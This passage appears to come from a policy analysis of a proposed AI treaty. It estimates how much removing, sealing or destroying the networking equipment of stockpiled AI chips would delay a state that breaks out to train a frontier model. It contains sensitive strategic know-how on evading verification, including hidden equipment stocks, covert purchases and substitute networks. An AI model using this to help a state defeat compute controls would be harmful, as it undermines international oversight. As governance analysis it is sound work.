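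The end of the boom would also remove most of the queue for equipment. Lead times could fall back to about the earlier one to three months, and even a state with no power over the manufacturers could then buy equipment fairly quickly. Because a treaty might itself end the delays seen in late 2026, those delays are a poor reason for negotiators to leave networking equipment out of it.

Product changes would lengthen the wait. Manufacturers replace their designs every few years, but the stored chips would still have their old adapters. After a decade in storage, a server with 400 Gb/s ports might need a type of transceiver that nobody made anymore. Making an old design again should be much easier than inventing a new one, but it would require a new production run and possibly the old test equipment.

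If factories had stood idle, they would have no half-finished parts in production. The government would have to restart the lines and then wait for lasers and switch chips to pass through every stage. A fire during the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 offers some evidence on how long this takes. In March 2021 it stopped an important production line at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips. The company restarted production in about a month and regained its previous output in just over three months. However, it still had its workforce, and many other companies helped with the repairs because they needed the chips.

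The wider shortage lasted much longer, although most factories were undamaged. Car makers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, car makers had to wait for chips. Average lead times for chips rose from about three months to about six in 2022, and fell only as demand weakened and new capacity opened. Yet chipmakers could prioritise particular products when governments and customers pressed them to. TSMC raised its output of microcontrollers, the simple chips that car makers lacked most, by about 60% in 2021.

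Reviving one cluster would resemble the repair at Naka or TSMC's change of priorities more than the recovery of the whole market, because the government would need only a small quantity and could ignore everyone else's orders. Restarting the lines would take about three months and making the parts another three to six, which gives the six to nine months in the table. This estimate is optimistic for factories that have stood idle for years, since their workers would have found other jobs and some machines would no longer work.

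Once the production lines and skills had gone, a state would have to build new capacity. The industry's estimates of one to five years are for experienced companies that can still buy machines from companies like Veeco. Without that experience or those machines, it could take longer. But the state would need only a small plant, because making 393,216 transceivers in six months is just over 1% of the production rate forecast for the world in 2026. Makers of military, medical or scientific lasers might also have kept some of the necessary skills.

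A treaty by itself seems unlikely to stop all production of networking equipment, because governments would have to close an industry that also supplies the ordinary internet, and telecom operators would still need spare parts. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade to rebuild concerned the loss of chips and chip factories, and there is no strong reason to apply it to switches and transceivers. Even if all production stopped, existing networks would still contain tens of millions of modules.

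### Taking equipment from existing networks

The textbook cluster's 393,216 transceivers equal about 0.7% of the modules of 400 Gb/s or more that manufacturers shipped in 2025. A large country with modern data centres could take them from equipment already in use, so it would not need newly made ones. Replacing a plug-in transceiver takes about two minutes, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. At that speed, 100 technicians working eight hours a day could remove all of them in a little over two weeks.

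Companies already sell used network equipment, which suggests that it can work reliably. Comtek's *Optical Network Hardware Market* recommends refurbished telecom hardware and repairs as a way to avoid long lead times, though Comtek sells both. A government could also requisition the spares that cloud companies and telecom operators keep for their own repairs.

Much of the networking equipment in ordinary data centres is slower than that in AI clusters, but it might be fast enough for a dense model like Llama. In the Llama example, traffic between servers averaged about 17 GB/s for each eight-chip server. Two 100 Gb/s links can carry 25 GB/s each way, which leaves little spare capacity.

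Older switches also have fewer fast ports, which limits the size of each cluster. With 32-port switches, the textbook three-tier layout connects 8,192 chips using 1,280 switches. Eight such clusters would contain 65,536 chips and need 10,240 switches, twice as many as with 64-port switches. The state would then have to join the eight clusters with slower links and use a low-communication training method such as DiLoCo.

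Compatibility is probably the greater difficulty. The transceivers at the two ends of a link must match in data rate, wavelengths and fibre type, and each must fit its port. Some switches accept only transceivers their manufacturer has approved, and older switches may not work with the newer transceivers that have no signal-processing chip. Technicians could avoid many of these problems by taking a switch along with its cables and the transceivers at both ends. They would still have to match the ports on the stored servers, perhaps with adapter cables or replacement network cards.

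Telecom equipment is less useful within a building. Its transceivers can send light over long distances, which makes them expensive and means they use a lot of power for a 50-metre link. Operators also have far fewer of them than cloud companies have short-range modules. But telecom equipment is well suited to connecting separate clusters. Google's DiLoCo run used 2–5 Gb/s between sites, while a single wavelength on a modern telecom link carries 400 or 800 Gb/s. A government that reserved one wavelength on each existing route would have ample capacity for this kind of training without waiting 12 to 18 months for new telecom equipment.

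The easiest source might be AI clusters that the treaty allowed to keep running. Their switches and transceivers would be the right speed and often the same types the stored servers had used. Inference needs little of this equipment, so a government could remove most of the scale-out network from a permitted data centre and use it to connect the stored chips. It could keep running its models there with a few links left for users' requests.

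## How long does it take to install the network and make it work?

A state with all the switches, transceivers and fibre it needs still has to install them and get thousands of links working together. Fast builders have done this in weeks. If the owner had sealed a cluster in place with its cables connected, restarting it might take one to four weeks. If inspectors had dismantled the network and packed it in crates, reinstalling it might add 18 days to eight months, depending mainly on the number of technicians and the quality of the records.

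### The steps of bring-up

Most of the following steps come from Nvidia's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure*, a guide to installing new networks. Ethernet clusters need much the same work.

1. **Plan the connections.** Engineers choose a layout and list both ends of every cable by rack, position and port. A script turns the list into a map that software can later compare with the finished network.
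2. **Place the racks.** Workers bring in the servers and switches and connect them to power and cooling.
3. **Lay and label the fibre.** At Colossus, xAI's first large cluster, installers cut each fibre to length, fitted its connectors and labelled it, as Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, describes.
4. **Clean and connect.** Light in a long-distance type of fibre travels through a core about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, so a speck of dust can block it. Technicians inspect and clean the ends before plugging them in.
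5. **Load firmware.** Adapters, switches and transceivers all run their own built-in software, and the versions have to be compatible. Nvidia has a tool that installs it on many devices at once, including transceivers.
6. **Test each link.** Software compares the actual connections with the map and counts errors. Nvidia wants a port to stay up for at least 125 minutes before engineers judge its error rate.
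7. **Test the whole network.** Engineers run collective-communication tests, in which many chips combine data as they would in training. Nvidia considers performance satisfactory if even the slowest result reaches 95% of the available bandwidth.
8. **Repair and repeat.** Technicians clean, reseat or replace the parts that failed, and the tests start again.

Testing is fairly quick because engineers can test all the links at once, but repairs take longer. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes in unusual detail the setup of a cluster with 4,088 H100s, 320 InfiniBand switches and over 12,000 connections. About 10% of the servers failed to boot at first. The wiring plan for the top tier of switches was wrong, so the network came up as eight networks that could not reach one another. After workers rewired it, many ports produced errors or kept switching between working and not working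 (known as flapping).

These faults appeared only under load, so Imbue sent as much data as possible through every port at once. Some switches temporarily crashed. Imbue kept the ports that kept working and disabled or repaired the others. Before finishing this work, it had already run training jobs on 100 to 200 servers. A state reviving a stockpile could likewise start using the healthy part of a cluster before the rest is ready.

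### Colossus and slower builds

xAI built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, with 100,000 H100s. According to Nvidia (2024), the facility and the supercomputer together took 122 days, but only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. If training began at the end of the 122 days, the building, power and cooling took up the first 103. xAI also saved time by using an existing factory building.

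The 19 days may not cover all the work on the network. Crews can lay fibre before the racks arrive, and the first training job may not have used all 100,000 chips. Kennedy, whose tour was sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, describes four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each, so xAI could have started with one of them. Nvidia supplied the network, so it had good reason to advertise the speed. Even so, the figure is strong evidence that a well-staffed company can get a large new network running in weeks.

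Other large projects have taken longer. Nvidia says systems of this size typically take many months to years, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* mentions an outside estimate of 24 months for Colossus. xAI later doubled the cluster in 92 days.

Its next site, Colossus 2, took longer to start. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the work from satellite images and company filings. xAI began clearing land in February 2025. By early September it had installed enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but some of the gas turbines were not fully connected. The first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips seems to have started in October, nearly eight months after land clearing began. The visible work on power and cooling lasted almost until then, which suggests that networking did not hold up the project. This is weak evidence, because satellite images don't show the inside of the building.

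The slowest case here is Aurora, a US government supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Workers finished installing its 63,744 GPUs in June 2023, but it didn't pass the performance milestone it was built for until May 2024, and researchers got full access only in January 2025. Aurora combined new processors with an unusually large network, and its engineers struggled with both. A state reviving proven hardware would probably have an easier time, but Aurora shows that a cluster can need many months of work after the last server is installed.

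### How often networks fail

Bring-up work continues during training because parts keep failing. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta's paper on Llama 3 attributes 35 of those interruptions (8.4%), about one every 37 hours, to network switches and cables, and far more to the chips and their memory.

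The network accounts for a smaller share of interruptions in newer data from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36 of the 678 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about 5%, to switches and cables. *SHIFT* (2025) cites higher figures from Alibaba and similar ones from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a table from ByteDance in which faulty optical cables account for less than 1% of failures.

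| Operator | What counts as a network failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Switches and cables | 8.4% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Alibaba | Adapters (9.1%) and optics (6.7%) | 15.8% |
| Azure, InfiniBand clusters | All network failures | 8.3% |
| ByteDance, over 10,000 GPUs | Optical cables only | 0.9% |

The operators count different things, which probably explains much of the spread. Some network faults may also be counted under other categories. In Meta's newer data, for example, another 9% of the interruptions were timeouts in the software that chips use to exchange data.

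Interruptions take up more of a job's time as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. If the network still caused 5.3% of failures, it would cause one every five or six hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between an adapter and a switch lasted five years on average, the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour. Meta's experience suggests that links stop jobs much less often than that.

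Software can limit the effect of many of these failures. Meta's new method keeps most of the chips running while one group restarts, which raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. Brief faults, such as link flaps, are more common than faults that stop a job. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a cluster of 64,000 nodes with ten flaps a minute, a deliberately pessimistic rate based on real clusters. Araujo and colleagues found that their MRC protocol made most flaps between switches harmless. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a switch cut training speed by about a quarter for a minute before it fully recovered. OpenAI's engineers also restarted four switches during a job on 75,000 GPUs without stopping it.

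A state that could use MRC might therefore begin training on a network with many known faults. An older network tolerates fewer faults. When about 10% of Imbue's InfiniBand network had problems, it could no longer reliably route traffic around them.

A reassembled network may have more faults in its first weeks than it had before storage. Meta (2024) reports that network cables fail most often early in a server's life. Technicians would also have to remake every connection, and some of their work would cause new faults. Araujo and colleagues mention that a technician repairing one link often disturbs its neighbours. Finding the faulty part can be slow too. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports that engineers had to run communication tests to locate bad adapters on a cluster of AMD chips, and that cleaning a transceiver was sometimes enough to fix the problem.

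The state doesn't have to repair everything. Imbue's rule of thumb is that 3% of machines with the newest hardware break every week, but a few bad machines fail repeatedly. If the state left out the worst 10% of its servers, its training run would take only about 11% longer.

### What storage does to networking parts

Nobody has restarted a large AI cluster after years in storage, and clusters with 400 Gb/s links have only existed for a few years. Any estimate of how well such a cluster would work after storage has to rely on general engineering knowledge and on the problems builders have had with new equipment.

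Lasers wear out mainly through the current and heat of normal use, so they should age slowly when switched off. Transceiver makers commonly test samples by storing them unpowered at about 85°C for 2,000 hours. Such tests can speed up some kinds of ageing but can't reproduce ten years of damp, dust and careless handling. Lasers that had already run for several years would also enter storage closer to failure.

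Damp can corrode metal contacts, and uncapped fibre ends gather dust. Cleaning removes most contamination but takes labour. Fibre ends stay cleaner in a cluster that is left cabled, because they remain plugged in. But crates with caps, dry air and padding could protect the parts better than an abandoned hall with the air conditioning off.

Lost records could cause more delay than worn parts. Nvidia warns customers that if they do not save the cable map, they will have to repeat the planning at the next bring-up. Software can rediscover most of the connections while a cluster is still cabled, but once the cables are in crates, only the map and the labels show where each one went. Engineers could draw up a new plan, since large networks follow regular patterns, but fibres cut for the old positions might not fit the new layout.

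Engineers would also need to fix software problems. The clocks on some of Imbue's new servers were so inaccurate that security checks blocked software installation. After years in storage, many clocks would have stopped and many security certificates would have expired. Engineers can fix both quickly if they have copies of the software and don't depend on the manufacturer's servers.

Nvidia's bring-up procedure also requires a licence for its network management software. A government that had broken a treaty might be unable to renew the licence, but it could use OpenSM, a free program that handles the essential management of an InfiniBand network, or switch to Ethernet. Araujo and colleagues ran some of their Ethernet switches on SONiC, an open-source operating system. Firmware is harder to replace, so the government would need to keep the right versions with the equipment. Imbue found that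 upgrading only half of a cluster could corrupt the management software's records and force restarts across the network.

If the original switches are gone, the newer the replacements are, the less likely they are to work with the old servers. An H100's adapter sends 400 Gb/s over four lanes of 100 Gb/s, while the newest switches use lanes of 200 Gb/s. Many of these switches can also run at the older speed, though this wastes capacity. A switch made ten years later might not support it, and the state would then need new adapters for every server. Modules with the same speed can also differ in shape, and Nvidia's 400 Gb/s optics for switches often have cooling fins that don't fit the adapters in servers. Storing the old switches avoids most of these problems.

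### Sealed in place or dismantled

Restarting a sealed cluster mostly means switching it on and repairing what has failed. Suppose that 10% of the 196,608 links in the textbook network for 65,536 chips need repair. If each repair takes half an hour, 200 technicians working eight hours a day could finish in about six days. If each takes an hour and the state has only 100 technicians, they need about 25 days. Testing adds a few days, some of which can overlap with the repairs, which gives the estimate of one to four weeks.

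If inspectors have dismantled the network, technicians also have to put back every switch and cable. With $L$ links, $m$ hours of work per link and $W$ technicians working eight hours a day, the cabling takes

$$D = \frac{L \times m}{8W}\ \text{days}.$$

The next table applies this to the same network. The times per link, staff numbers and extra testing times are assumptions, since builders have published little about them. Mounting each switch takes two hours of work.

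| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Work per link | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Mounting 5,120 switches | 3 days | 6 days | 13 days |
| Laying and connecting fibre | 8 days | 41 days | 164 days |
| Extra testing and repairs | 7 days | 21 days | 60 days |
| **Time added by dismantling** | **18 days** | **68 days** | **237 days** |

All three cases assume that every part is on site, the hall has power and cooling, and crews work seven days a week. The fast case looks demanding but possible. Colossus would have needed about 300,000 links if its three network tiers had full bandwidth, and 500 technicians working at 10 minutes per link would have connected them in less than 13 days. The slow case would apply to a state with few trained people and poor records. A government in a hurry would probably find more than 100 technicians, so a delay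 of three to ten weeks seems most likely.

If the servers had gone to a warehouse too, workers would have to move 1,024 racks of 64 GPUs each, the rack size used at Colossus. If xAI installed all of its racks within the 19 days, workers could install these within about 12 days at the same pace. Technicians could start connecting the first racks while others were still arriving. But the move might cause damage that this schedule doesn't account for. Imbue had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of its servers, probably because maintenance work had jostled them.

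The delay also depends on how much of the network inspectors dismantle. If they removed the switches and transceivers but left the labelled fibre in its trays, technicians would only have to clean and connect the ends. At six minutes per link, this would take 200 people about 12 days, compared with 41 days in the middle case.

A state could save more time by building a smaller network first. The design with one link per eight-chip server, which should be enough for a job like Meta's Llama run, needs only 16,384 links for 65,536 chips in four clusters. Connecting these links would take less than a day in the fast case, three and a half days in the middle case and two weeks in the slow case. The state could begin training on this network and add the remaining links later if it needed them.

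## How much breakout time would controls on networking gear add?

Taking the network away from 100,000 stored chips would probably delay a state's large training run by three weeks to five months if the factories that make switches and transceivers were still working. The added delay would be about a month at most if the state also had to spend four months building a powered hall, or if it could run its chips at half their normal efficiency on improvised equipment. Shutting down production could make the delay much longer, but a state with a usable substitute network would not have to wait.

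### Six treatments

A treaty could treat the networking equipment of stored chips in six ways:

1. No control. The owner may use the equipment, sell it or leave it connected to the powered-down chips.
2. Counting only. The owner declares its switches and transceivers, and inspectors check the figures. The MIRI draft goes part of the way, since every state would have to list the "associated interconnects" of its chip clusters in a register and update it at least every 90 days.
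3. Sealing it with the chips. Inspectors either seal a whole hall with the cables still connected or pack the network into crates and put them in the same warehouse as the servers.
4. Sealing it apart from the chips, at another site in the same country or abroad.
5. Destroying it, while factories go on making more.
6. Destroying it and limiting production. The draft already lets its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no state can stockpile them before withdrawing. A treaty could extend the cap to switches and transceivers.

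Counting networking equipment adds no delay, because the owner still has everything it needs, but it can provide earlier warning. If a company declares 8,000 more switches than its cloud business could use, other governments can ask why months before anyone breaks a seal on the stored chips.

### When a missing network causes a delay

Let $T_\text{network}$ be the time a state needs to obtain its network and connect it, and $T_\text{other}$ the time it needs for the slowest of its other preparations, such as building a hall. Both begin when the state decides to break out, and neither includes the final tests that any revival needs. If the state will not start training until the network is complete, the missing equipment delays it by

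$$W = \max(0,\ T_\text{network} - T_\text{other}).$$

The next table combines this with the earlier estimates for a cluster of 65,536 chips. Those were three to ten weeks to reconnect a dismantled network, a few weeks to three months to replace it from working factories, and six to nine months if the factories have stood idle. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 50% more parts. That should make little difference to supply times, and a government could keep installation times similar by hiring more technicians.

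| Treatment | Delay if a powered hall is ready | Delay if the hall takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| No control | None | None |
| Counting only | None | None |
| Sealing with the chips, cables connected | None | None |
| Sealing with the chips, in crates | 3–10 weeks | None |
| Sealing apart, in the same country | 3–10 weeks, plus transport | None |
| Sealing abroad, if the host refuses to return it | 6 weeks to 5 months | Up to about 1 month |
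| Destroying it, factories working | 6 weeks to 5 months | Up to about 1 month |
| Destroying it, factories idle | 7–11 months | 3–7 months |
| Destroying it, production lines gone | 1–5 years | 8 months to almost 5 years |

The right-hand column assumes that a state builds a data centre in four months, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre in the data Finke cites. A treaty would gain even less against a slower builder. But the left-hand column is probably the better guide for the United States and China, because under the MIRI draft both would keep large data centres running for inference. Either could switch off some of those chips and use their power and cooling for the stored ones.

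Removing a hall's transformers as well as its switches would add no delay if the state could replace both in the same five months. Removing both would still guard against the possibility that the state has a hidden stock of one but not the other.

### Training slowly instead of waiting

The figures in the table assume that the state waits for a complete network. It could instead start at once with whatever equipment it has. If the run normally takes $T$ and the chips work at efficiency $e$ without the missing equipment, the slow run takes $T/e$, which is $T/e - T$ longer than normal. The state can choose the faster option, so the missing network adds at most

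$$\min\left(W,\ \frac{T}{e} - T\right).$$

Estimating the added breakout time requires choosing the size of the training run. Anthropic recently gave unusually direct evidence of how much computation a leading model needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar statement and said that some of the models had used much less.

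According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. It covers most of the company's models but not necessarily the largest. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the strongest models may have used more, and considers $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for one of them, though this is a guess. So $10^{26}$ operations is a reasonable target for a state that wants a model close to the 2026 frontier and can match Anthropic's methods. A state with less efficient methods would need more.

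An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 40% use, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about $4 \times 10^{19}$ per second, so the run takes

$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{19}} = 2.5 \times 10^6\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

(The earlier figure of 12 days assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed.)

Suppose the missing equipment would take six months, or 182 days, to arrive. At $e = 0.5$, the slow run takes 58 days, which is 29 more than normal, so the state would start immediately and face a delay of 29 days instead of six months. At $e = 0.1$, the slow run takes about 290 days, roughly 260 more than normal, so the state would finish sooner by waiting, and the delay is six months. The two options take equally long when $e = T/(T+W)$, which is about 14% here.

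A state could do better still by starting slowly and switching to the full network when it arrives. In the $W$ days before then, it does $eW$ days' worth of normal training, so it finishes $(1-e)W$ days late. At $e = 0.1$, this reduces the delay from 182 days to 164. The saving is small, but a state always gains something by starting early.

The result depends heavily on $e$. By the earlier arithmetic for Meta's Llama run, a single 100 Gb/s link per eight-chip server might allow an efficiency of about 70% if the chips could compute and exchange data at the same time. A country with many ordinary data centres could probably find enough equipment for that. A country with few data centres might have to train on only the chips it could connect, and $e$ would then be their share of the total. If it had enough switches for 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, $e$ would be 0.1.

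Substitute equipment would shorten the longest delays in the table. If a state can reach $e = 0.5$ with equipment the treaty doesn't restrict, the run in the example finishes 29 days late even if transceiver production has stopped worldwide. At $e = 0.1$, permanently closing the factories would delay the run by 260 days instead of one to five years. Limits on production would therefore add much more delay if the treaty also keeps substitute equipment scarce.

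Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into distributed training that could let a state build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This might stop $e$ from rising further, but people would still know about DiLoCo and the other methods already published.

A missing network would delay reinforcement learning less than ordinary training. In the earlier example, generating text takes 80% of the computation, so the whole process would still run at 36% efficiency if the updates ran at 10%. A reinforcement-learning run of $10^{26}$ operations would then finish about 52 days late, compared with as much as six months for ordinary training. This applies only to a state that already has a capable model to improve.

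### Larger and smaller runs

The 29-day figure comes from one run on one size of cluster. The next table varies the number of chips but keeps the target of $10^{26}$ operations and the six-month wait.

| H100-equivalents | Normal run | Maximum delay at $e = 0.5$ | Maximum delay at $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 182 days | 182 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 96 days | 182 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 182 days |
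| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 3 days | 26 days |

Networking controls delay a state with a small stockpile longer than one with a large stockpile, because a state with a million chips can waste most of its capacity and still have enough. The table oversimplifies this difference, because a larger cluster also needs more equipment, which would lengthen the wait and probably lower $e$. But a state with a million chips could connect only 100,000 of them.

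The size of the run matters just as much. With 100,000 chips, reaching the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ operations takes seven hours on a normal network and 29 days at 1% efficiency. The draft sets a lower limit of $10^{23}$ for further training of models that existed before the treaty, which the same chips would pass in 42 minutes on a normal network. No plausible control on switches would keep a state with a large stockpile below either limit for long. For a run of $10^{27}$ operations, which normally takes 289 days, the delay at $e = 0.5$ could reach the full six months, or three months if the state started on the slow network and later switched to a normal one.

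Progress in algorithms would shorten these delays. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a state could match a model that once took $10^{26}$ operations with about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The run would take just over three days, and a missing network would add about three days at $e = 0.5$ or 29 days at $e = 0.1$. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, but its drafters expect that some progress might continue. McCandlish's statement is consistent with this. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers begin at $10^{25}$ operations, because a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone can miss capable models.

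### Equipment that arrives gradually

Working factories would not deliver everything on the last day of a six-month wait. Suppose the equipment arrives at a steady rate over $W$ days, technicians connect it immediately, and only connected chips do useful work. After $t$ days the state has connected a share $t/W$ of its chips, and has completed as much work as $t^2/2W$ days of normal training. It finishes when

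$$\frac{t^2}{2W} = T, \qquad t = \sqrt{2WT} = \sqrt{2 \times 182 \times 29} \approx 103\ \text{days}.$$

The run finishes 74 days late instead of 182, even though unconnected chips contribute nothing. The real delay would be somewhat longer than 74 days, because the state would have to adjust the run repeatedly as the cluster grew, and some deliveries might be useless until others arrived.

Idle factories would deliver almost nothing at first, so the state would have to wait most of the six months or train slowly. To predict the delay, inspectors would need to know when the first tenth of the equipment could arrive, because a tenth of the usual switches might be enough to train a dense model like Llama.

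### Hidden stocks

All these estimates assume that the treaty controls nearly all of the equipment, but a government could keep some back. The draft gives states 120 days after it takes effect to list and consolidate their chip clusters, which would also be enough time to move switches out of a data centre.

Stored networking equipment would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from the power they draw, but equipment in a warehouse draws no power. It is also compact. A network with one link per eight-chip server would need about 600 switches and 50,000 transceivers for 100,000 chips. At about 28 litres per typical switch and 0.03 litres per transceiver, this equipment would take up about 19 cubic metres and fit in one 40-foot shipping container, even with generous packaging. The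 textbook three-tier network would need perhaps ten containers.

A state with such a stock would only have to install it, so destroying the rest of its equipment would delay it no longer than storing the network in crates would, and probably less, because the smaller network needs far fewer cables. Counting switches could help before the treaty begins, while sales records still show how many each company bought. Reconstructing those figures years later would be much harder.

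The networks in permitted data centres are a larger problem than hidden stocks, because a state could move switches from those data centres to the stored chips. Sealing or destroying the stored chips' network makes little sense unless the treaty also reduces the spare network capacity of the chips that stay in use.

### Purchases before withdrawal

A state can also order equipment before it breaks out. Each month of secret preparation cuts a month from the $T_\text{network}$ that other governments would measure from when the seals are broken. If the state starts four months early, the 7–11 months for idle factories fall to 3–7 months. If working factories can supply the state, the same head start removes almost all of the delay from destroying the network.

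The treaty's notice period matters here. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, while Finke recommends four. Finke considers a case in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips for a large run and has begun to build a data centre. Members could fall behind if they had to wait longer than that country needed to build it. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements.

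A state could give notice, order new switches and then refuse to surrender or disable its clusters. If factories were working, it could have a complete network before either notice period ended. But it would have announced its intentions, and other governments could stop selling it equipment and prepare sanctions. A state that secretly bought the equipment for its ordinary data centres would give no warning. Finke describes a related risk in treaties with a fixed end date, where developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand.

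Monitoring new purchases would therefore do more to counter early buying than sealing old equipment would. It would also produce false alarms, because companies that run ordinary cloud services buy the same types of switches in large numbers.

### Seizure at home and storage abroad

Storing the network in a second warehouse in the same country adds only the time it takes to drive there. A government willing to break the seals on its chips will break those on its switches the same day. Nearly all of the delay comes from dismantling the network, so it would be almost as long if the crates were next to the servers. The one advantage of a second site is that inspectors have two places to watch, and trucks travelling between them would be hard to explain.

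Storage abroad is different because the government can't seize the equipment. If the host refuses to return it, the government must wait as long as it would if inspectors had destroyed it. But if the treaty ends lawfully, the owner gets everything back. The draft's withdrawal clause already offers a similar option for chips.

Choosing who should hold the equipment would be difficult. A small neutral country might give in to pressure from the United States or China. The two could instead hold each other's equipment, so that a state that broke the treaty would lose its own network and leave its rival with two. This would give both a reason to comply, but if either expected the treaty to fail, it would be tempted to act first, while it still held the other's switches. Finke discusses a similar arrangement, in which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and treats it as the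 more favourable case, which negotiators can't count on.

### The objection that networking limits are easy to reverse

Scher and Thiergart point out that a government could easily undo limits that depend on networking equipment. They compare this to the United States withdrawing from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal after US political priorities changed. They think an agreement that had to last for decades would need more permanent measures.

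But they add that many other verification methods would also fail if a state openly worked against them for years. Special circuits inside AI chips, for example, would not restrain a government that built its own chips without them.

The objection is strongest against the design they discuss, in which chips stay powered and a slow connection replaces a fast one. Because the equipment is switchable, a government could restore the fast connection in minutes. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that removes the equipment, because reinstalling it takes weeks, and a state whose equipment was abroad or destroyed would first have to replace it.

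A large reversal would also be hard to hide from inspectors who were still on site, because hundreds of technicians would have to carry switches into the hall and connect tens of thousands of fibres in front of cameras. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, which would leave weeks for a response if the government let them in. If it expelled them, other governments would know something was wrong but might no longer know how far the work had got.

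Networking controls are not permanent, and the removed equipment could be seized. But the chips in sealed storage could be seized just as easily, so this objection is not a reason to leave their network attached. It is mainly a reason not to treat removing the network as a substitute for having fewer chips.

### What an extra month is worth

Even a 29-day delay could matter if the response window is already short. In Gan's model, a pausing country must detect a secret advance and respond before its rival catches up. The time it has to do so shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the shortest window that can sustain voluntary cooperation.

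If the rival depended on stored chips and a missing network added 29 days to its catch-up time, the window would not reach that critical length until about month 23, based on interpolation between Gan's published values. A one-month delay would therefore prolong cooperation by roughly four months. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the rival cannot prepare its network unnoticed and has no other chips to use.

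The model also sets a low standard for success. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would go undetected within the window about 68% of the time. This monitoring deters governments only because the expected loss from detection makes cheating no better than complying. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a breakout would need more monitoring or a longer delay.

### Compared with destroying the chips

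Until replacement equipment arrives, a network that limits chips to efficiency $e$ slows a training run as much as destroying a fraction $1-e$ of the chips. Removing the network of 100,000 chips therefore has the same effect as destroying 50,000 of them if $e = 0.5$, or 90,000 if $e = 0.1$.

Destroying the network would cost less than destroying half or more of the chips. At the prices used earlier, the textbook network for 100,000 H100s is worth about $430–740 million, while half of the chips are worth about $1.6 billion and nine-tenths about $2.8 billion. The surviving chips would also keep most of their value for a lawful restart.

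But a state can find substitutes for a switch much more easily than for an AI chip. If inspectors destroyed all 100,000 chips, the state could not start even slowly until it obtained new ones. How long that took would depend on production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom would ship 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than five days. The textbook network for the same number of chips needs about three and a half days of the world's transceiver output. While both industries are working, a state with access to the factories could soon rebuild one cluster, whether inspectors had destroyed its chips or its networking gear.

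Losing the chips would cause a longer delay than losing the network if a treaty controlled chip production. The MIRI draft already includes monitoring of chip factories, and its drafters estimate that rebuilding both chips and factories would take a decade. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the delay would exceed the 29 to 260 days that a missing network could add to the run in the example.

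Destroying chips also prevents uses that a lack of networking gear would not. Running a finished model needs little networking, so a state that broke the seals could run thousands of copies of its existing models as soon as it had power. If those models were good enough to help with AI research, the state could use them to look for more efficient training methods while it waited for switches.

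## Can networking gear be defined, counted and sealed?

Inspectors could probably count and seal the network of a known AI cluster. Defining the equipment in general terms is harder, because ordinary data centres use the same Ethernet switches, transceivers and fibre. In 2022, the United States tried to define AI chips partly by their bandwidth. Nvidia designed new chips with bandwidth just below the limit, and the government dropped the bandwidth test a year later.

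### What the MIRI draft covers

Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" in Article II of their draft treaty as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. The definition matters most in Article VII, whose rule on powering off unverified hardware would cover network switches. But Article VII doesn't require the owner to count the switches or keep them in the building. The articles that do set such rules apply mostly to AI chips.

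| Subject | Rule for AI chips | Rule for networking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Location, type, quantity and serial numbers | Only the chips' "associated interconnects" |
| Transfers | 14 days' notice and approval | None |
| Destruction | Supervised, with a certificate | None |
| Production | Monitored from fabrication to installation | Only if an annex lists it as "relevant hardware" |
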